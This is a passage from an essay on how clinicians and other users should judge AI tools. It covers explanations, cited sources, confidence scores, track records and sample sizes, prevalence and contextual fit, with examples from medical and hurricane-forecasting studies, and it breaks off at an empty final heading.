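In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visual explanations of AI decisions with and without an accompanying text by a language model. The text raised both their perceived understanding and their trust. The rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust (0.239 of 0.255 points).

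That supports the clinicians at Emory, who expected understanding to raise their trust. But users can feel they understand a tool when they have misread its explanation, or when the explanation itself is false. A stricter test would ask them to predict what the tool would do with a slightly different case. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) gives a reason to worry about a mistaken sense of understanding. Interfaces that explained an AI system's advice improved users' understanding and trust, and these improvements partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance.

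Some users judge an AI's answer by whether it comes with an explanation rather than by what the explanation says. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 28 of the 308 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when it came without an explanation, and one said that the absence made the answer "too hard to trust". A missing explanation is a poor reason to reject an answer if the same software would have produced a fluent explanation for the opposite answer, as it did in this experiment.

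### Better results without better judgement

The third premise, that understanding lets users spot errors, has the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI tools. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

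Kim and colleagues' experiment helps explain this mixture. They asked 308 American adults eight questions on obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw an answer to each question from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. They didn't know how accurate Theta was and never learned whether an answer was correct. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

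| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the results for right and wrong answers, since each participant saw equal numbers of both. Without sources, participants did slightly better overall when they were given an explanation. It raised their agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 points, but also raised their agreement with its wrong answers by nearly 5.

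How much such an effect helps depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose that the same two shifts occurred with a tool that is right 90% of the time. The share of correct final answers would change by

0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ +9.4 percentage points

With a tool that is right only 20% of the time, it would change by

0.2 × 11.0 − 0.8 × 4.6 ≈ −1.5 percentage points

An explanation that mainly makes people more likely to follow a tool's advice will look useful in a study of a good tool and harmful in a study of a bad one. This may explain some of the disagreement among the 13 clinical studies. It also makes better performance with explanations weak evidence for the third premise. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, found such an improvement among 4,302 lay people who classified radiology reports as normal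 or abnormal. Whether explanations helped them catch errors can only be determined by looking separately at the cases where the AI's prediction was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures separately how often participants followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. With explanations, they followed 74.6% of correct advice, up from 69.9%, and overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, down from 40.0%. The second change is well within chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from clinical research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

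### Explanations that users can check

Explanations sometimes expose errors. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, the AI system, Theta, answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants could check this answer by dividing the two figures, without knowing anything about Brazil. They relied less on wrong answers with inconsistencies like this than on other wrong answers.

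An older pair of experiments had similar results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had Siemens factory workers look for defects in pictures of electronic products. All of them saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. Workers with only the score overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those who also had the heat map overruled 96.9%.

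The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The heat map again improved overall accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with the heat map overruled fewer of the wrong predictions (50.8%) than those without it (57.7%). They were more accurate overall because they followed correct predictions more often.

One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers also had a picture of a faultless product. When the heat map highlighted a component, they could compare it with the same component in the picture. A radiologist has no picture of the patient's lungs without the suspected lesion, so interpreting a highlighted shadow takes as much skill as it would without the heat map. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so this explanation is not certain.

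### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Sources should pass this test easily, because users can read them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when physicians read the sources behind an AI's answers. The team built CORA, a tool that uses a language model to answer questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then revise their own.

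The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No comparison group reconsidered without CORA, so some of the gain may have come simply from thinking again. The more interesting result concerns the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | No passage seemed supportive | At least one passage seemed supportive |
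|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians had good reason to defer to CORA when its answer appeared to be supported, because it was right in 121 of these 144 disagreements. In the other 23, its answer was wrong, so no passage could truly have supported it. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the point at issue. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified. When physicians saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 disagreements, and they kept a wrong answer in 33 of those.

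The study had only 23 cases, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the cited passages generously. The perceived support would then be partly a result of the physician's trust rather than a cause of it.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, but the linked pages were mostly accurate. The researchers also took the links from a different AI product than the one that wrote the explanations. CORA showed the passages its model had used to produce the answer, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Users can more easily discover that an answer is wrong from a source that wasn't used to produce it.

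A confidence score gives the user even less to check. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 American clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with a tool that was right 81% of the time. High confidence scores raised trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. With low scores, the clinicians trusted the tool less, agreed with it less and took longer. Their caution with low scores was sensible, but their response to high scores shows that users may assume a confident tool is correct. Jackson and colleagues describe another study in which showing the tool's certainty generally improved clinicians' diagnostic performance but reduced it when the tool was highly certain.

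### When a fall in trust is a success

If explanations help users catch errors, they should sometimes lower trust. Of the ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured clinicians' attitudes, four found that explanations raised trust or similar attitudes, three found a fall and three found no change. In two of the three that found a fall, the tool was explaining wrong advice.

Suppose the head-scan tool flags a bleed, and the heat map shows that it responded to a harmless calcium deposit. The radiologist dismisses the flag and trusts the tool a little less. A study that measured only trust would conclude that the heat map had failed, even though it helped the radiologist spot a false alarm. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who note that interpretable models can produce distrust as well as trust, because they let users work out which is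 deserved. The experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* likewise agreed that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI.

Users who catch some errors still don't know how many they have missed, so catching some is not enough to make trust warranted. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged AI answers to 315 clinical cases. One model, OpenAI's o3, could search the literature, examine images and use clinical calculators, and the physicians could see it doing so. In one case, the patient had a racing heart and badly controlled asthma. Without these tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. With them, it looked up the guidelines, found that adenosine is dangerous for such patients and recommended verapamil instead.

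The physicians preferred the reasoning with visible tool use in 84% of cases. They ranked o3's answer first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right, but also in 49 of the 205 cases where it was wrong. So nearly a third of the answers they were most willing to adopt were wrong, even though they had seen how the model reached them.

That figure probably overstates how readily they would act on a bad answer. They had to rank three models' answers in every case, so when all three were wrong, they had to rank a wrong answer first. The study also cannot show that visibility caused the model's good ratings, because the version with tools was more accurate (35% against about 22%). Users may not be able to inspect such traces anyway. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because newer models, such as GPT-5, hid these details.

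Trust can also be warranted without explanations. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which rests on being able to interpret a system, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that it works. One of the heart-failure physicians favored extrinsic trust, saying that good predictions in 100 patients would matter more than knowing how the tool derived its numbers. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including the view that clinicians need some transparency about a technology, but no in-depth account of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. On that view, published error rates are better grounds for trust than heat maps.

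### Contesting, auditing and justifying

The four-premise argument is therefore a weak general case for explanations, mostly because of its first and third premises. But it assumes that explanations are meant to help one user make one better decision, and there are other purposes. Atf and Lewis use "explicability" for the broader aim of letting users and the people affected by an output understand it and, if necessary, challenge it.

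The nurse Melissa Beebe was sure that a sepsis alert had failed to allow for a patient's leukaemia. Her own judgement needed no improvement, but she needed evidence to dispute the alert. If it had listed the readings behind it, she could have shown the physician which of them the leukaemia explained and asked for an exception.

Auditors can use explanations that give clinicians little help with an individual patient. A radiologist may ignore a bright patch near the edge of the scan in one heat map, but a hospital physicist who reviews 500 heat maps and finds the same patch on every scan from one machine has discovered that the tool is responding to the scanner. Auditors can also use documentation to check other things, such as whether the training data included any patients over 80.

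Clinicians also have to justify decisions to other people. Some of the physicians Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed cared little about explanations for their own use, but thought they might be important for communicating risk to patients. A patient deciding whether to have a heart pump can reasonably ask what the estimate takes into account, even if the answer doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

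These uses don't require explanations to improve users' accuracy, so the disappointing experiments are not evidence against them. They do require the first premise to be true, perhaps more strictly than before. Documentation can meet that requirement, since an auditor can compare it with the data. Citations are useful even if the model ignored them, because anyone can check whether the cited guideline supports the recommendation. Written reasoning is riskier. A nurse who shows that a model's stated reason for an alert is mistaken may get that alert withdrawn, but if the stated reason was not the real one, the fault that caused the alert remains and could affect the next patient.

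## What a track record shows

How persuasive the heart-failure physician's 100 good predictions would be depends on who chose the patients and who checked the results.

The radiologist could consult three records of the head-scan tool's accuracy. Stated accuracy is the figure the vendor gives. Tested accuracy is what someone other than the vendor found in a trial. Observed accuracy is how often the radiologist has seen the tool give the correct answer.

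Stated accuracy is evidence that the tool once reached that figure on cases the vendor picked, using the vendor's definition of a correct answer. In a trial, the vendor doesn't make those choices. The Stockholm hospital, for example, could compare three products fairly because it ran them on the same scans, whereas the three brochures would have used different sets. But a trial only provides evidence about its own patients, and accuracy can change from one hospital to the next. Observed accuracy comes from the user's own hospital and patients, but each user sees few cases and seldom learns the correct answer in all of them.

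### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose the radiologist tries the tool on 20 scans, later learns the correct answers, and finds that the tool got 18 right. That is 90%, the accuracy given in the manual. But the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit this result, runs from about 68% to 99%. A tool that is right only 80% of the time would get at least 18 scans right in about one in five such trials.

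To tell 90% from 80%, the radiologist needs more cases. A standard calculation starts from the assumption that the tool is right 80% of the time (p₀) and asks how many cases would expose that assumption as false if the truth is 90% (p₁). It allows a 5% risk of rejecting the 80% figure when it is correct, and demands an 80% chance of rejecting it when the tool really is right 90% of the time:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

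n = (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.3)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 108

So the radiologist needs about 108 checked cases. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more, about 363 to tell 90% from 85%. The physician's 100 predictions would be a fairly good sample by this standard, since 90 right out of 100 gives an interval of about 82% to 95%. For a survival calculator, though, the outcomes would take years to come in.

### Rare conditions

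The 108 cases are enough to judge overall accuracy, but a radiologist cares more about missed bleeds, and only scans with a bleed can show how often the tool misses one. To tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%, the radiologist needs about 1,080 scans if one in ten contains a bleed, and about 10,800 if one in a hundred does.

Chronic subdural haematomas are rarer still, with eight among the Geneva researchers' 2,153 scans. At that rate, it would take about 29,000 scans to see 108 cases. A radiologist who reads 20 head scans a shift, 200 shifts a year, would need more than seven years to read that many, and the vendor would probably have replaced the software by then.

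Very large weaknesses show up after fewer cases. The Geneva tool's two out of eight gives a confidence interval of 3% to 65%, well below its overall sensitivity. But a tool that has caught all of the first 20 bleeds could still be missing about one in seven.

A hospital could shorten the wait by collecting the rare cases on purpose. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to advice, suggests showing new users a library of cases selected to illustrate a system's strengths and weaknesses. With 30 stored chronic subdurals, a radiologist could learn in an afternoon what would take years to learn from ordinary work. The paper leaves open how to design such a library. A set full of difficult cases, for example, would make the tool look worse overall than it is.

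### When users check only some of the outputs

These calculations assume that the radiologist learns the correct answer every time. In practice, a busy radiologist may look closely at the scans the tool flags and only glance at the others.

Two hypothetical tools each process 1,000 scans, 100 of which contain a bleed. The first flags 90 of the bleeds and raises 90 false alarms. The second flags 60 of the bleeds and raises 60 false alarms. A radiologist who checks only the flagged scans would find that half of each tool's flags are right, but the first tool missed 10 bleeds and the second missed 40. More scans would not reveal this difference if the radiologist still checked only the flagged ones.

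Similarly, a bank that lends only to applicants its software approves never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

A tool's advice can also change the outcomes that users later use to judge the tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

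The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the right answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, so it was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

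| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The 105 physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification after 60 patients whose recoveries were unrelated to their labels. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The ratings did not predict how the physicians had used the drug. The second experiment did not include this question.

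The physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. Because they gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive", about 65% of those patients would have recovered in the first experiment, against 48% of the others. Anyone who compared the two groups would have concluded that the AI's labels were informative. A fair comparison would include only treated patients, who recovered equally often whatever their label.

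Even with that comparison, a single physician could not have been sure whether to trust the labels. A typical participant treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, so the difference between the groups had a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. A physician who began with some trust in the labels had no strong reason to abandon it. The first experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it appears.

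The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment. A typical physician there saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, with the same recovery rate for both. That is enough evidence to rule out a large effect, yet the physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for one group. That rating and the 69.5 in the first experiment are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many of the physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered without considering how often untreated patients did.

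Vinas and colleagues point out that physicians normally work with classifications that others have tested, and that deferring to one may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar. Nobody told the participants whether this system had been validated. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of attributing the labels to an AI, since the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among lay people without describing the labels as an AI's work.

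### What people do with a stated figure

If personal experience is slow and partial, users might do better to rely on a published accuracy figure. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which people trusted a system more when its stated accuracy was higher. In one of them, participants estimated jail terms for 20 legal cases.

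*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with the help of a machine's predictions. They trusted the predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. The effect almost disappeared when the 50% came with an explanation in terms of frequencies. Perhaps some participants had responded to seeing a number without working out what it meant.

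People can also give too little weight to a good accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, copying its answers would have raised their accuracy by about 26 percentage points. The more confident participants were in their initial answer, the less often they changed it when the AI disagreed.

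The accuracy that users observe may affect their trust more than the quality of a tool's explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers whose accuracy ranged from 3% to 97%, with better and worse explanations. Trust followed observed accuracy more closely than explanation quality. But a difference in accuracy that large is easy to notice in fewer than the study's 108 cases.

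### Accuracy on similar cases

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every scan, so the radiologist might learn more from the tool's accuracy on scans like this one.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 272 American adults, who guessed from a person's age, education, job and other details whether that person earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and each of these groups got different information about the AI's reliability. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 40 real ones and learned the correct answer after each.

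The researchers produced the similar-case figures by training a second, simpler model on the AI's successes and failures. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics and calculated how often the AI had been right about each group. A participant might see, for example, that the AI's accuracy was 80% overall and 82.5% for similar people.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
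|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. The overall figure made participants more likely to follow the AI, but it couldn't help them decide when to follow it. It also could add little to their scores, since someone who copied every prediction would have scored 80%, just two points more than the average person working alone. An overall figure could be far more useful for a tool that is much better than its users, if they were willing to act on it.

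In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for physicians from this experiment. They report that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while stating its accuracy on similar past cases did. The experiment's results match this, but showing a plain confidence score worked at least as well as showing similar-case accuracy. They also say similar-case accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong, though the original results are less encouraging on that point.

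The researchers chose the AI's eight wrong predictions in the main task so that four came with a suitably low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, participants who saw similar-case accuracy had 45% lower odds of following the wrong prediction than those who saw the prediction alone, but when it was high, their odds were nearly double. Misleadingly high confidence scores almost tripled the odds, though the difference between the two kinds of figure could have been due to chance.

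Applying the idea in a hospital raises the sample-size problem again, because the more closely past cases must resemble the present one, the fewer there are. A figure for "chronic subdurals in patients over 80" could be based on three scans. A vendor that shows such figures should also show how many cases each one is based on.

### Losing trust after an error

Experience can also mislead users who give an error too much weight. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Behzad and colleagues call this aversion a major barrier to using such systems, but also cite later work in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

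More recent studies suggest that people can rely on AI too much as well as too little. The students who kept switching to a chatbot's answer after it had been wrong four times in a row relied on it too much, the opposite of algorithm aversion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors within a single game. In its quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, but the players knew them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to learn from play which were good.

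An AI could answer a question before the moderator had finished reading it. A wrong early answer lost points and kept its team from answering that question again, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

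That apparent algorithm aversion wasn't typical. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of each muting with the best possible moment, worked out afterwards with full knowledge of the questions. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, but the early mutings came almost ten questions too soon on average. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and together those eight captured 79% of the possible gain. The players were skilled and found out within seconds whether an answer was right, which is much better feedback than most professionals get.

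How people interact with a tool can also distort their view of its record. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people review a system that located objects in photographs. Some only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the objects. Those who redrew the boxes thought the system less accurate and trusted it less. Perhaps people remember an error better when they correct it than when they only mark it. In two further experiments, where people adjusted lists of words that indicated a text's topic, the extra work made no difference.

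Although the system's accuracy stayed constant, all the participants in the photograph experiment thought it was getting worse, and those in the text experiments thought it was getting better.

### Hurricane forecasters and a public record

Hurricane forecasting avoids most of these problems. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours and scores all its forecasts after the season. It scores forecasters and models the same way, and it counts a model's forecast whether or not anyone followed it. Predictions also don't affect a storm's path, whereas the physicians' choices affected which patients recovered.

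Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain the method. Track error is the distance between where the forecast put the storm's centre and where it really was. They compare forecasts only for the same storms at the same times, so that no model can look good by having had easier storms. They also compare each forecast with a simple baseline that knows only past storm behaviour and the storm's current motion:

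skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline was off by 293.5 nautical miles on average, the official forecast by 81.4 and Google DeepMind's model by 66.5. That gives the official forecast a skill of 72% and DeepMind's model 77%. The model did not win everywhere:

| 2025 season | Track error, DeepMind (nautical miles) | Track error, official | Wind error, DeepMind (knots) | Wind error, official |
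|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days ahead | 66.5 | 81.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days ahead | 173.1 | 168.5 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | 45.3 | 52.6 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead | 87.3 | 111.9 | 16.7 | 14.2 |

A record like this lets outsiders check the maker's own figure. Google DeepMind (2026) states that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2025, the DeepMind model's average track error at three days (66.5 miles) was about the same as the European physics-based model's at two days (65.2). At five days, however, the two models were equally accurate. At three days, the DeepMind model was less than half a day ahead of the official forecasts, which were already better than the European model.

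The three-day Atlantic comparison covers 103 forecasts, close to the radiologist's 108, but they come from only about a dozen storms. Two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors, so the record provides much less evidence than 103 independent forecasts would. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, told Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that performance over a whole season matters more than performance in any one storm. James Franklin, a former branch chief there, calculated that the model had beaten all others that season but still urged caution, calling it in some ways more difficult to use than the older tools.

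The forecasters came to rely on the model in stages. *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) reports that they ran it on past storms before the 2025 season. It did well enough for them to consult it alongside their other models. By October they trusted it enough to predict that Hurricane Melissa, then a Category 1 storm, would reach Category 5, the highest category. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 the centre added the model to some of the model blends that forecasters use as a guide.

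In October 2026, National Hurricane Center forecasters based their predictions for Hurricane Isaias closely on DeepMind's, while many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, attributed the choice partly to the physics-based models' inconsistency and partly to the AI's performance so far. Conventional models had at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle, where DeepMind's model had put it from the beginning, according to KJZZ.

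By then the model had a second season of results. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September its track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed.

People who have to order an evacuation need a forecast that is steady as well as accurate, and the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around at first. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. For Isaias, Brennan found the AI models more consistent than the physics-based ones, so a forecaster who had seen only one of these storms would have had the wrong idea of the model.

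People can disagree about what a track record supports even when the scores are public. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast beats any individual model when scored over multiple storms. In the Atlantic, that is true for 2023 to 2025 among the models that had been running for all three years. DeepMind's model had not been running that long, but in 2025 it beat the official track forecast up to three days ahead in the Atlantic and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific.

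### When the tool changes

Much of the forecasters' confidence was based on results from 2025, and Google has since produced a newer version, WeatherNext 3. Strictly speaking, a track record applies only to the version that was used. This is a bigger problem for the radiologist, who may have needed years to gather a useful record that an overnight update can make outdated.

How relevant a tool's track record remains after an update depends on what changed. A new menu doesn't make the old results less relevant, but a model retrained on different scans may have new weaknesses, even if its average accuracy has gone up. Unless the vendor explains the change, the radiologist can't tell which kind it was.

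Daily use won't quickly reveal a fall in accuracy either. Noticing a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 86 checked cases, by the same calculation as before. People often see trends that aren't there, as in Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments, and they can also miss real ones. In the same group's earlier study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), the system's accuracy rose for some participants and fell for others, with no detectable effect on their trust.

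An update can improve a tool but make it look worse. Suppose the vendor lowers the alarm threshold, so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% and specificity falls from 90% to 85%. In 1,000 scans with 100 bleeds, the tool misses 5 bleeds instead of 10 but raises 135 false alarms instead of 90. A radiologist who checks only the flagged scans will find that the share of correct flags has dropped from 50% to 41%, and may easily overlook the five extra bleeds the tool caught.

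The best way to check whether a new version is better is to run it on old cases. If the hospital keeps 1,000 scans with known answers, it can run both versions on them and look only at the scans where they differ. Suppose they differ on 40, and the new version is right on 28 of those and the old one on 12. Two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. The hospital could therefore detect an improvement of 1.6 percentage points in an afternoon, which no radiologist could do from memory. The vendor must not have used these scans for training, or the new version may have learned the answers.

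Weather forecasters can check a model against public records of past storms. Local 10 reports that the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but predicted wind speeds less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind error to a third when applied to the 2025 storms. They already knew how those storms had turned out, so new storms will be a harder test. The correction also applies only to the model's single forecast, not yet to the sets of multiple forecasts that professionals mostly use, so the two outputs now deserve different levels of trust. Still, a forecaster who waited for the corrected version to build its own track record would meanwhile be using wind forecasts whose errors are well documented.

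## Fit with the working context

An AI tool's track record comes from particular patients at particular hospitals. Another hospital may differ in which patients it scans, why it scans them, and who is available to act on the results. Contextual fit covers four kinds of match between the original setting and the new one.

| Fit with | What has to match | How a tool with good published accuracy can fail |
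|---|---|---|
| The cases | The kinds of patient, and how common the condition is among them | Few patients here have bleeds, so most flags are false alarms |
| The task | What the tool predicts and what the user has to decide | It detects blood, but the surgeon needs to know whether the bleed is growing |
| The workflow | When and where the output appears, and what staff do next | The flag appears ten minutes after the radiologist has signed the report |
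| The institution | Rules, staff and equipment | It needs a blood test that the laboratory can't run at night |

These failures would not show up in the manual's accuracy figures, because those figures only compare the tool's outputs with the correct answers on a fixed set of scans.

### The share of flags that are right

Suppose three sites buy the head-scan tool, with its sensitivity and specificity of 90%. At a trauma centre, 30% of head scans show a bleed. At a general emergency department 5% do, and at a service that reads scans remotely for small clinics, 2% do. In every 1,000 scans, the trauma centre has 300 with a bleed, of which the tool flags 270, and 700 without, of which it flags 70. So 270 of its 340 flags are right, or 79%. In general:

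share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| Scans with a bleed | Correct flags per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans | Share of flags that are right | Unflagged scans that contain a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 0.2% |

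A radiologist who moves from the trauma centre to the emergency department uses the same software, but two in three flags are now false alarms. The radiologist should trust each flag less than before, even though the tool has not got worse. The flags are still useful, because a flagged scan in the emergency department is six times as likely as an average scan there to show a bleed. That is a good reason to look at the scan again, but not enough to justify calling the surgeon.

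Real services differ about as much. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes an emergency department where 14.3% of the patients scanned had a bleed and about 70% of a detector's flags were right. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covers 61,704 scans that radiologists read remotely. Of those scans, 2.7% showed a bleed, and only 21% of the detector's flags were right. This detector was a different product with lower sensitivity (75.6% against 87.2%) and slightly lower specificity. But by the formula, only about 28% of the first detector's flags would have been right on the second set of scans, so prevalence explains most of the gap.

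The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but they vary somewhat. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector's output with radiologists' reports on 48,208 scans. The detector found 87% of acute bleeds but 67% of chronic ones, and 96% of large bleeds but 75% of small ones. It would therefore be less sensitive at a hospital with many elderly patients who fell weeks ago, whose bleeds are more likely to be chronic, than at a trauma centre.

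The detector's overall sensitivity was 81.5%, well below the 93.6% recorded when the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that it did worse than its clearance figures, but its specificity was higher (97.4% against 92.3%). At the prevalence they found, 46% of flags would be correct under the clearance figures and 69% under the observed ones. Radiologists there would have had fewer false alarms and more missed bleeds than the clearance figures suggested, and missed bleeds are harder to notice.

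A tool's performance can vary even within one hospital. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* found higher sensitivity in patients with neurological symptoms, higher specificity in trauma patients, and a decline in performance during night shifts. Software isn't subject to fatigue, so the decline probably comes from which patients arrive at night, how staff scan them, or the readings used as the correct answers.

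### A detector in daily use

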